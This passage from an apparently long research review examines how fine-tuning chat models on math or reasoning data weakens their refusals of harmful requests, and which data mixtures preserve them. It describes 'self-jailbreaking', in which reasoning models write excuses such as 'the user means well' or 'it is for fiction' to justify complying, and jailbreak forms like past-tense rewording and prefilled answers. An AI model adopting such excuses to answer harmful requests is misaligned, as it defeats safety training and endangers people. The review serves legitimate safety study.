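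These counts depend on the significance threshold and the judge. With five comparisons per model, the Bonferroni correction raises the threshold for s1.1-32B on physical safety to 15 points, and the model then shows a loss on four of the five sets instead of all five. Cho and colleagues also used a classifier that rates severity from 0 to 4, and by that measure both models got worse on all five sets, so the difference between them disappears. OpenThinker-32B's average severity on hate speech rose from 0.54 to 0.90, although HarmBench flagged no more of its answers than before. HarmBench's instructions exclude vague or very short content, so the answers may have become worse without more of them being flagged.

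The comparison is also weak evidence about the effect of math. Cho and colleagues list both models as math-trained, but OpenThinker's 114,000 examples include code, science and puzzles, and Yong and Bach describe the s1.1 data as 1,000 science, math and puzzle items. (Cho and colleagues give 59,000 for s1.1, which is probably the size of the collection those items came from.) Neither group gives the share of math in the s1.1 data. The broader loss came from the s1.1 corpus, which is about a hundredth the size of OpenThinker's, but these figures don't show which corpus was narrower.

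One model with the same starting point learned only from math, through reinforcement learning. Its rate rose by 5.8 points on BeaverTails and by 2 points on general harmful questions, though the second rise is within sampling error. It didn't rise on the other three sets. The four sets other than BeaverTails are each too small to reveal a 5.8-point rise, but together they have 418 prompts, which is enough, and their combined rate went from 9.6% to 9.3%. The small loss therefore seems confined to BeaverTails, but that set covers many kinds of harm, so the loss could still be spread over several of them.

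### Eleven categories and five training sets

Bhardwaj and colleagues designed their CatQA test for this kind of question. It has 50 questions in each of 11 categories:

- illegal activity
- child abuse
- hate, harassment and violence
- malware
- physical harm
- economic harm
- fraud
- adult content
- political campaigning
- privacy violations
- tailored financial advice

The results by category appear only in a chart, without numbers, so the affected categories can't be counted exactly, but the overall rates set a minimum. To count as affected, a category that starts near 2% has to rise by about 10 points, because with 50 questions a smaller rise could be sampling error. After low-rank tuning on code, the model gave harmful answers to 46.4% of all the questions. At least five categories must be affected to produce that total, even if the model gave harmful answers to every question in them.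 For math, at 31.1%, the minimum is three. Either count could be as high as 11.

Their four separate test sets allow a rougher count. Comparing the rates after tuning with those of the original Llama 2 model gives the number of test sets, out of four, on which each model got worse by more than sampling error:

| Tuning | Code | Chinese | English | Math | Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-rank | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
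| Full | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 |

The count of three sets for math under full tuning is generous. On two of them, the model went from about 3 harmful answers to about 11, out of roughly 200, and neither rise would survive a Bonferroni correction. But the Hindi training set, which covers everyday requests on many subjects, produced the narrowest loss under both methods and the smallest average loss. In this experiment, how widely the loss spread depended on its size rather than on how narrow the training data was.

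The models also have much the same weak spots whatever data they were tuned on. All ten tuned models had their lowest rate of harmful answers on DangerousQA, whose questions are built around adjectives such as "racist" and "toxic". The code model that answered 46.4% of CatQA harmfully did so for 8.6% of DangerousQA. Qi and colleagues likewise found that the same four categories were weakest for every harmless dataset they tried. They suggest that the pretraining text may cover the categories unevenly, and that strengthening the weak ones in advance could make harmless fine-tuning safer. If the weak spots come from the starting model, tuning on math and tuning on code should expose the same ones. CatQA's categories come from the list of prohibited uses that Qi and colleagues compiled, so one could test this directly with the numbers behind the chart.

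Counting categories also gives them equal weight, even though they aren't equally serious. One CatQA question under financial advice is about using tax loopholes to pay less tax on retirement income, which plenty of accountants would answer. A model that starts answering such questions has lost much less safety than one that starts answering the questions about child abuse.

### Chinese and Vietnamese

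Bhardwaj and colleagues also translated CatQA into Chinese and Vietnamese, using a language model and then a human annotator to correct its mistakes. They gave both versions to the models tuned on the Chinese and English sets. These are the rates of harmful answers, in percent:

| Test language | Before | Chinese set, low-rank | English set, low-rank | Chinese set, full | English set, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
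| English | 2.2 | 36.0 | 33.2 | 28.9 | 34.0 |
| Chinese | 15.3 | 55.7 | 54.6 | 49.4 | 54.5 |
| Vietnamese | 10.2 | 53.4 | 53.8 | 39.8 | 51.1 |

The loss spreads beyond the language of the training data. Low-rank tuning on English alone raised the rate of unsafe answers by 31 points in English, 39 in Chinese and 44 in Vietnamese. The higher starting rates in Chinese and Vietnamese don't explain the larger rises there, because they left less room for an increase. As a share of the questions that the original model handled safely, the loss was 32% in English, 46% in Chinese and 49% in Vietnamese. Llama 2 probably had less safety training in Chinese and Vietnamese, so its refusals in those languages may already have been weaker.

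Training on the Chinese set did no more damage to refusals in Chinese than training on the English set did. Under full tuning, the Chinese set did less damage in all three languages, though only the 11-point gap in Vietnamese is too large to be chance. Half of the Chinese set is in English, and neither set contains Vietnamese.

Bhardwaj and colleagues didn't run these tests on their math and code models. GSM8K is in English, so it's reasonable to expect some loss in other languages after training on it, but the Alpaca results can't show how much. Yong and Bach also tested their reasoning models mainly in English.

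The only figures for a reasoning model on translated requests show the opposite pattern. Latif and colleagues translated the SORRY-Bench requests into five other languages and scored the answers with the benchmark's judge. VibeThinker-1.5B, a small reasoning model, fulfilled 83.0% of the original English requests but only 25.9% of the translated ones. A Qwen2.5 chat model of the same size fulfilled 13.1% of the English requests and 18.3% of the translated ones. Taken at face value, these figures suggest that the reasoning model is far less safe than the chat model in English but only slightly less safe in the other languages.

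A small model may fail to help with a translated request because it can't write a useful answer in that language, which isn't a refusal. The scoring could also miss harmful answers, because Latif and colleagues translated only the first 3,000 characters of each response back into English before judging it, and used a small translation model. They warn that a low score on requests written in cipher doesn't prove refusal, and the same caution seems right for translated requests.

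### Excuses that fit any request

Training on a single subject could affect many kinds of harm through self-jailbreaking, in which a model makes excuses in its reasoning trace for answering harmful requests. Yong and Bach found self-jailbreaking across the harm categories in StrongReject, which include hate and discrimination, non-violent crimes, and illegal goods and services. However, they show the breakdown only as a chart of cases by topic. Measuring how widely the loss spreads would require the rate of harmful answers for each topic before and after training.

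The totals are too high for the loss to be very narrow. The s1.1-7B model gave harmful answers to 80.2% of the 313 prompts, or all but 62, so it can't have kept all its refusals on any topic with more than 62 prompts. Phi-4-mini-reasoning, which was trained only on math, gave harmful answers to at least 60%, or about 188, while its starting model did so for fewer than 16. Yong and Bach set a low bar for calling an answer harmful, which inflates these numbers, but they apply it to every topic.

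They also sorted 100 of these traces, from five models, into six types of excuse. The most common were assuming that the user means well, treating the request as hypothetical and pointing to a possible good outcome. The mix varied between models. All six types moved the activations of s1.1-7B toward compliance and lowered its measure of perceived harm, though by different amounts:

| Excuse | Change in compliance | Change in perceived harm |
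|---|---|---|
| The user means well | +2.8 | −4.1 |
| The situation is hypothetical | +4.4 | −3.5 |
| Something good could come of it | +3.2 | −3.3 |
| It might be legal | +2.6 | −1.9 |
| It is for education | +3.5 | −3.1 |
| It is for fiction | +2.9 | −3.0 |

The differences between types are mostly within the reported uncertainty. None of the excuses depends on the subject of the request. The excuse that a user is writing a story, for example, fits a request about a bomb as easily as one about a stolen credit card. If a model learns to make these excuses from math problems, there is no obvious reason they would be limited to one kind of harm.

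### One shared weakness or several

*Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) argues that models produce harmful answers through one mechanism shared by all types of harm, which gives a more general reason to expect a broad loss. In one experiment, the researchers pruned three chat models by removing selected weights, then trained the original and pruned versions on Dolly for one pass. They scored the answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1. Pruning cut the average score after training from 0.300 to 0.036 for Llama-3.1-8B, from 0.204 to 0.083 for a 14B Qwen model and from 0.224 to 0.153 for a 32B one. If harmless training works by reactivating a shared mechanism, the subject of the training data wouldn't limit the damage. However, these scores are averages over all the requests, and the effect was much weaker in the largest model.

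The repair method of Bhardwaj and colleagues points in the same direction. They took 100 CatQA questions that the English-tuned model had answered harmfully and trained Llama 2 on those questions and answers. The difference between the original weights and the damaged ones is their safety vector. They made one vector for each tuning method and added half of it to every model, whatever its training domain. For the model with low-rank tuning on math, the rate of harmful answers fell on all four tests:

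| Test | Before repair (%) | After repair (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CatQA | 31.1 | 10.5 |
| HarmfulQA | 16.5 | 2.1 |
| AdversarialQA | 24.7 | 3.4 |
| DangerousQA | 6.3 | 0.5 |

A vector made without math data repaired much of the damage from math training, including on questions unlike those used to make the vector. This is consistent with a shared weakness but doesn't prove one. A vector that makes a model refuse more in general would lower all four rates even if math and general instructions caused damage in different ways. Testing the model on harmless requests that merely sound dangerous would help check for this general effect, but Bhardwaj and colleagues didn't do so.

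A shared weakness can't fully explain the results for s1.1-32B and OpenThinker-32B. In the simplest version of that explanation, training would multiply the odds of a harmful answer by the same factor on every test. For s1.1-32B, the odds rose 9.2-fold on BeaverTails but only 2.1-fold on physical safety. For OpenThinker-32B, they rose 3.5-fold on BeaverTails and fell slightly on hate speech. Both gaps are too large to be chance, and the refusals that held up better differed between the two models.

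### Whether narrow data cause a narrow loss

The evidence suggests that when math training causes a large loss of refusals, the loss is broad. Phi-4-mini-reasoning is the clearest case, and the math-tuned Llama 2 models got worse on at least three of their four tests. Training on GSM8K also worsened the average result on all three tests used by Yan and colleagues. Only the 32B model's loss after reinforcement learning looked confined to a single test set, and that loss was small.

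Neither math-only nor mixed training data consistently spreads the loss of refusals across more kinds of harm and languages. When the loss was broader in one model than in another, it was usually also larger on average. This is partly because a larger rise in harmful answers passes the threshold on more tests. A fair comparison would first match the models on the size of their overall loss. For example, a researcher could train one copy of a chat model on math and another on a mixture, stop each run once the overall rate of harmful answers had risen by 10 points, and then compare the categories. If the math model's losses were concentrated in fewer categories, the narrow data would be a plausible cause.

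The Olmo 3 RL-Zero models allow an easier first comparison, because one was trained only on math and another on a mixture. Latif and colleagues report only totals for them, and even the direction of the math model's change from the base model depends on the test and the judge. In a supplementary comparison, the math model's rate of harmful answers was lower than the base model's with each of two Claude models as judge (46% against 50%, and 20% against 28%), but higher with a GPT model as judge (41% against 33%).

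The label for every answer is public, so anyone could tally the labels by hazard without training a model or generating new text. AILuminate has 100 prompts for each of 12 hazards, such as privacy, hate and self-harm. That is enough to detect a rise of about 13 percentage points from the base model's rate, before correcting for testing 12 hazards.

These models never had full safety training, so the count wouldn't show which trained refusals disappear. For a chat model that starts at 5%, reliably detecting a 10-point rise on each of 12 hazards would take about 240 prompts per hazard, or nearly 2,900 in all.

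## What adding other data to a math corpus preserves

A developer who wants a math-trained model to keep refusing can add other tasks, other styles of answer, answers written by the model itself, or examples of refusals to the training data. People call all of these "mixing", but they preserve different things. Several of the best-controlled mixing experiments measured abilities such as reading or following instructions, so they can show that a mixture preserves those abilities, but not that it protects refusals.

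### Other tasks

*Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Mathematical Reasoning Finetuning through Mixed Training* (Reynolds, 2025) compared training on math alone with training on mixtures of math and language inference. The model was Flan-T5-Base, which has only 250 million weights. The math problems were linear equations with one unknown, such as 24 = 1601c − 1605c. In language inference, the model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither.

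Every run that included math made three passes over the same 392,702 equations. Each mixed run added language examples to every batch in a fixed ratio, so it took more steps. Those ratios determine the number of language examples given below.

| Training (math : language) | Language examples seen | Math accuracy (%) | Language accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 3.1 | 81.0 |
| Math only | 0 | 12.0 | 16.5 |
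| 1:1 | 1,180,000 | 12.0 | 86.2 |
| 3:1 | 393,000 | 11.7 | 85.6 |
| 7:1 | 168,000 | 11.7 | 84.5 |
| 15:1 | 79,000 | 11.7 | 83.8 |
| Language only | 1,180,000 | 1.6 | 86.9 |

Reynolds's results show that training on math alone can wipe out a model's performance on another task, and that a mixture can prevent this without reducing math performance. Most of the loss came early, with language accuracy falling below 40% within the first 1,000 steps. However, Reynolds measured language accuracy rather than refusals, and Flan-T5-Base isn't a safety-trained chat model.

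The 16.5% is about half of what random guessing among three answers would score. The model had probably stopped giving any of the three, perhaps because it replied with numbers. It may have lost the expected answer format more than its understanding of the sentences. If so, it would resemble the reasoning models that still recognize harmful requests but no longer refuse them.

All the mixtures included examples of language inference, the task that Reynolds later tested, and all the models trained on them beat the original model on it. Their scores therefore don't show whether a model keeps an ability it is no longer trained on. Reynolds didn't test a third task that was missing from both parts of the mixture. By analogy, the way to protect refusals would be to add examples of refusals, and the experiment gives no reason to expect that code or chat data would protect them.

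The 15:1 mixture still included about 79,000 language examples, although they made up only 6.2% of it. The math scores may be equal partly because the model was too small to learn much. A 780-million-weight version reached 90.8% after training on about 2 million equations, so adding language data might lower math scores in a model that can learn more. Reynolds ran each condition once.

There is little evidence on whether adding data from other tasks preserves refusals themselves. Adding code to math in RL roughly halved one model's loss of refusals, but the comparison used only one run of each kind. The OpenThinker models learned from math, code and science together and still became much less safe.

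### Other styles of answer

A math corpus can also mix answer formats, such as answers with and without written reasoning. In *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Preserves Prior Knowledge Better*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025) tested such a mixture on Qwen2.5-VL, a family of models that take both images and text. They taught the models to solve jigsaw puzzles by listing nine shuffled pieces of a photo in the right order. Before training, the models solved none of the test puzzles.

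The mixture was half bare answers and half answers with reasoning written by GPT-4o. For comparison, Zhang and colleagues trained a copy of each model on the puzzles with RL, had it answer the training puzzles, and kept the correct responses. They then trained the original model on those responses with ordinary SFT. This second corpus has only one style of answer, but its text comes from a model closely related to the one being trained.

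Both kinds of data taught the puzzles about equally well, but the mixture did more damage to an older skill, finding an object in an image from a phrase that describes it. In the 3B model, accuracy on that skill fell from 88.8% to 74.0% with the mixture and to 84.6% with the RL copy's answers. In the 7B model, it fell from 90.0% to 26.5% with the mixture and to 81.4% with the RL copy's answers. The 7B model did worse with the mixture than with either half alone (32.9% for bare answers and 52.5% for GPT-4o's reasoning), so the variety in the mixture did not protect the skill in that model.

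They repeated the experiment with competition-style math on two text-only Qwen2.5 chat models. The table gives accuracy in percent. GSM8K and IFEval (a test of following precise instructions) measure abilities the models already had.

| Answers in the training data | 3B: new math | 3B: GSM8K | 3B: IFEval | 7B: new math | 7B: GSM8K | 7B: IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 21.3 | 84.1 | 71.6 | 32.1 | 90.1 | 80.6 |
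| Bare answers | 23.4 | 15.1 | 64.0 | 30.3 | 21.8 | 57.2 |
| Reasoning by GPT-4o | 35.4 | 79.9 | 68.0 | 45.0 | 85.8 | 64.4 |
| Half of each | 32.3 | 77.9 | 72.8 | 40.6 | 72.7 | 73.3 |
| Reasoning by the RL-trained copy | 37.8 | 83.0 | 72.7 | 53.4 | 90.3 | 80.0 |

Models trained on the RL copy's answers learned the most new math and kept their older abilities almost unchanged. Those trained on the mixture did worse on every measure except the 3B model's IFEval score, which was tied. The 7B model trained on the mixture for half as many steps as on the data from GPT-4o or the RL copy, which may have limited how much new math it learned. Training on bare answers severely lowered GSM8K scores, presumably because the models learned to skip the working they needed.

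IFEval is the closest of these tests to measuring refusals, since models learn both to follow instructions and to refuse in chat training. The 7B model scored much higher on IFEval after training on the mixture than after training on GPT-4o's reasoning alone, though still about 7 points below the original model. Mixing styles may therefore help a little to preserve some habits. Zhang and colleagues didn't measure refusals, so we can only guess whether this extends to safety.

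### Why it matters who wrote the answers

Zhang and colleagues explain the difference with perplexity, which measures how unexpected a text is to a model. For a text of n tokens, it is

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ log pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to token i. If the model gave every token a probability of one half, the perplexity is 2. If it gave every token one tenth, the perplexity is 10. The original models found the RL copy's answers much less surprising than GPT-4o's.

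Zhang and colleagues connect this to forgetting using the same dot product of gradients that He and colleagues used to score training examples. The dot product is the same in either order, so if training on one text would make a second more likely, training on the second would make the first more likely by the same amount. Zhang and colleagues argue that when a model already assigns a solution high probability, its earlier training probably contributed to that, so training on the solution should support the earlier knowledge.

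The symmetry is exact only for very small steps from the same weights. The argument also assumes that the influence of one text on another stays about the same from pretraining onward. And a solution could be likely for reasons unrelated to the ability at risk, such as the ability to refuse.

GPT-4o's reasoning also differed in quality. Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-4o the correct answer and asked it to write a plausible path there without revealing that it knew the answer. Training on such explanations might do harm regardless of who wrote them, but another of their experiments is evidence against this. They stopped RL on the puzzles early, when the model still solved fewer than 5%, and paired its reasoning with the correct answers. That reasoning must have been mostly poor, yet training on it preserved the older skills about as well as training on the successful copy's responses did. After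 this training, the 3B model kept 84.5% accuracy at finding objects and solved 84% of the puzzles.

Stopping RL early also saves compute. For the 7B math model, RL took 96 GPU-hours and the SFT that followed took 2.5. A developer who has already completed the full RL run could use that model, which also kept its GSM8K and IFEval scores. Generating answers for SFT is more worthwhile if a short RL run is enough.

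The closest evidence on refusals comes from Fraser and colleagues, who found that training a model on its own answers to general instructions reduces its safety less than training it on answers from other sources. The same should hold for math solutions if the perplexity explanation is right. One could test this directly by training two copies of a chat model on GSM8K, one with the original solutions and one with correct solutions the model wrote itself, and comparing their refusals.

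### Fifty examples of refusal

Adding refusals has a far more direct effect. Yong and Bach retrained s1.1-7B from the original Qwen chat model, using the same 1,000 reasoning examples plus 50 from a safety dataset called STAR-1. Each STAR-1 example has a reasoning trace that considers a request in light of a written safety policy. They did the same with a Llama 3 model. These are the rates of harmful answers, in percent:

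| Test | Qwen, no safety data | Qwen, 50 examples | Llama, no safety data | Llama, 50 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrongReject | 80.2 | 4.9 | 81.7 | 8.1 |
| StrongReject, reworded in the past tense | 88.6 | 16.8 | 89.4 | 17.2 |
| StrongReject, with the start of an answer supplied | 92.1 | 14.6 | 93.8 | 14.4 |
| WildJailbreak (disguised requests) | 90.7 | 19.7 | 94.1 | 24.6 |

The Qwen model went from answering four in five of the StrongReject requests to declining more than 95% of them. It still wrote excuses in many of its traces, but Yong and Bach found that the safety examples had lowered its score on the compliance direction, which may be why the excuses no longer led it to comply. Its scores on graduate science questions and competition math didn't fall.

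They didn't add 50 ordinary examples as a control. Still, it's hard to believe that any 5% increase in the data would cut the rate by 75 points, and the result held for two model families. More seriously, they tested only harmful requests, so a model that had started to refuse anything that sounds dangerous would get the same scores.

More examples of the same kind would hardly have helped. A Llama model trained with the complete STAR-1 set, about 1,000 examples, gave harmful answers to 7.8% of StrongReject requests and 21.4% of WildJailbreak requests. STAR-1's requests are plain, so Yong and Bach suggest that a model needs to see disguised requests in training to resist them.

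### Choosing the safety examples

Because the s1.1 corpus also covers science and puzzles, *DataRx* (2026) is a closer test for a math corpus. It mixed safety examples into GSM8K at several ratios and trained a Llama, a Qwen and a Mistral chat model on the mixtures. A small number of examples from the Aegis dataset cut the rate of harmful answers substantially, but adding more sometimes raised it again. *DataRx* suggests that the selected examples may have covered too few kinds of harm, so the models learned those cases instead of a general rule.

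In these runs, safer models also tended to refuse more harmless requests. *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) reports the same problem when there are too many safety examples. A developer therefore has to test each ratio with both harmful and harmless requests.

Making refusals about 5% of the training data has often been enough to preserve safe behavior. According to *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), Bianchi and colleagues found in 2023 that a training set with roughly 5% refusals could train a model to respond safely to about 95% of toxic prompts. Yong and Bach's 50 examples were also just under 5% of their corpus. But these results don't show whether the share of refusals or their number matters. In a corpus of a million math problems, 5% would mean about 50,000 refusals. A few hundred might be enough if the number is what matters, but that's untested here.

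Safety examples can also weaken a model's reasoning, and here too the effect depends on which model wrote them. *ThinkSafe* (2026) trained reasoning models on safety examples written by themselves or by other models. Qwen3-1.7B lost 22.6 points on reasoning tests after training on safety examples written by an R1 distillation. For an 8B distillation, removing the reasoning from the safety examples raised the average rate of harmful answers from 19.1% to 33.7% and lowered reasoning accuracy from 67.6% to 64.1%.

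The STAR-1 result may not carry over to every model. *Beyond SFT* (2025) found that STAR-1 improved safety more in a distillation of DeepSeek-R1 than in other models, and attributes this to STAR-1's similarity to DeepSeek's style. It also found that SFT on safety data often reduced reasoning scores. The safety training came after the reasoning training, whereas Yong and Bach combined the two, which might explain why their model kept its scores.

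In *SafeChain*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025) also trained two R1 distillations on safety traces as a later stage. They report better safety and no loss across six reasoning benchmarks. But in Yong and Bach's comparison, a model trained on the SafeChain data gave harmful answers to 22.3% of the StrongReject requests, against 8.1% for their Llama model with 50 safety examples. The choice of safety examples can evidently matter more than their number.

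A model can also write its own safety data, which is useful when the company that trained it hasn't released the original set. In *GR-SAP* (2026), a chat model generates both requests and responses, and a second model checks the responses. *GR-SAP* found that rewriting unsafe responses as refusals worked better than deleting them. But the paper shows the risk of this with an example in which Llama 3 agreed to help write a vivid murder scene for a crime novel. Many people would consider that a good answer, and a model trained to refuse such requests would be less useful to novelists without being much safer.

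*Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) describes a way to avoid some of these drawbacks. The model writes a response, and a copy of the model with extra information in its prompt provides a training signal for each token. Compared with SFT on responses the model had written earlier, this method lowered the average rate of harmful answers, reduced wrongful refusals and preserved more reasoning ability. A model's own answers may therefore work better as training data when the model writes them during training.

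### Removing one part of a large mix

Tulu 3 (2024) introduced the public training mix that Reddy and colleagues later filtered. To test the effect of removing data, it compared Llama 3.1 8B models trained on the complete mix with models trained on versions missing one part. Its safety average combines several tests, some of which also reward answering harmless requests, so it isn't a refusal rate.

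| Part removed | Safety average | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.1 | 76.2 | 31.5 |
| Safety data | 74.7 | 76.9 | 32.6 |
| WildChat (real conversations) | 95.2 | 75.8 | 31.8 |
| Math | 93.5 | 64.1 | 23.5 |
| Persona data (math, code and precise instructions) | 93.9 | 76.8 | 30.1 |

Removing the safety data was the only change that made the model less safe, lowering its average safety score by 18.4 points. Removing the conversations raised that average by 2.1 points, so there is no sign that they protected refusals. Removing the math lowered GSM8K accuracy by 12.1 points but changed safety by less than half a point. In this mix, the model could learn a lot of math with no measurable loss of safety.

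Without the safety data, the model scored only about 1 point higher on each math test. The developers concluded that safety data were largely independent of the rest of the mix.

These runs taught a pretrained model math and refusals at the same time, so they don't show whether math training would remove refusals that a chat model had already learned. They suggest that keeping safety data in the mix whenever math is in it is an alternative to repairing that damage. The developers don't report how much the safety average varies between seeds, but the variation would have to be very large to explain an 18-point drop.

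### Two corpora with much of the same math

Olmo 3 Think and OpenThinker3-7B allow a similar comparison for long reasoning traces. Ettinger and colleagues built Olmo's SFT mix partly from OpenThoughts3, the corpus used to train OpenThinker3. Of the 2.27 million examples in the 7B model's mix, about 753,000 are math examples from OpenThoughts3 and another 188,000 are science and code examples from the same corpus. The mix also includes about 90,000 safety examples, or 4% of the total. OpenThinker3's developers used no safety data.

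Ettinger and colleagues tested both models, along with Qwen2.5 7B, the chat model family that OpenThinker3 came from. Higher scores are better in every row:

| Test | Qwen2.5 7B | OpenThinker3-7B | Olmo 3 Think 7B after SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench (refusals) | 80.1 | 26.7 | 67.8 |
| WildGuardTest | 87.5 | 48.8 | 90.2 |
| StrongReject | 78.2 | 56.7 | 74.8 |
| WildJailbreak, harmful (refusals) | 13.4 | 0.3 | 23.4 |
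| WildJailbreak, harmless (answers) | 99.3 | 99.2 | 99.1 |

Olmo's refusal rate on HarmBench was 41 percentage points higher than OpenThinker3's. It also answered 99.1% of the harmless requests in WildJailbreak, so it wasn't simply refusing everything. A model can evidently train on three quarters of a million math examples with long traces and still refuse harmful requests at a fairly high rate.

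OpenThinker3 began as a chat model that already refused, while Olmo 3 Think began as a base model that didn't refuse reliably. That difference should have made OpenThinker3 refuse more, so it can't easily explain why Olmo refuses more. But Olmo's mix also had about 90,000 conversations and 359,000 examples of following precise instructions, and Olmo trained for two passes, where OpenThinker3's recipe called for five. Any of these could have contributed to Olmo's refusals, although the Tulu 3 results make the conversations an unlikely cause.

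Olmo's Think model refused only 23.4% of the disguised requests in WildJailbreak, even though its training mix had 41,100 safety examples from a dataset of the same name. Olmo 3 Instruct, which answers without a reasoning trace, refused 80.9% after its own SFT stage. The same kind of safety data may do much less against disguised requests in a reasoning model than in a chat model.

Ettinger and colleagues came close to separating these influences. They trained a small test model on 100,000 OpenThoughts3 examples, then repeated the run with up to 100,000 examples added from one other category at a time, including safety data, conversations, precise instructions and other languages. Adding safety data raised the average of nine ability tests from 39.2 to 40.9 and left math almost unchanged (74.6 before, 74.2 after). They report no safety scores for these runs, so the results don't show which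 addition protects refusals. If the models still exist, testing them on harmful requests would provide the missing scores.

### The addition that protects refusals

Of the four additions, only examples of refusals have direct evidence of protecting refusals during math or reasoning training. Yong and Bach varied little besides these examples, and the GSM8K runs in *DataRx* extend the result to a math-only corpus. The model's own answers are the next best candidate. They replace the original answers more than they add to them, so a developer could combine them with examples of refusals.

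If a model trained on a mixed corpus refuses more than one trained on math alone, the variety of subjects may not be the reason. Many large mixes routinely include safety data, while math sets such as GSM8K have none, and a few percent of refusals in the mix may explain the whole difference. A fair test needs four training runs from the same chat model: math alone, a mixture of subjects, and each of these again with the same 50 refusals added. If adding the refusals brings both models to the same refusal rate, the choice between narrow and mixed data would matter little for safety.
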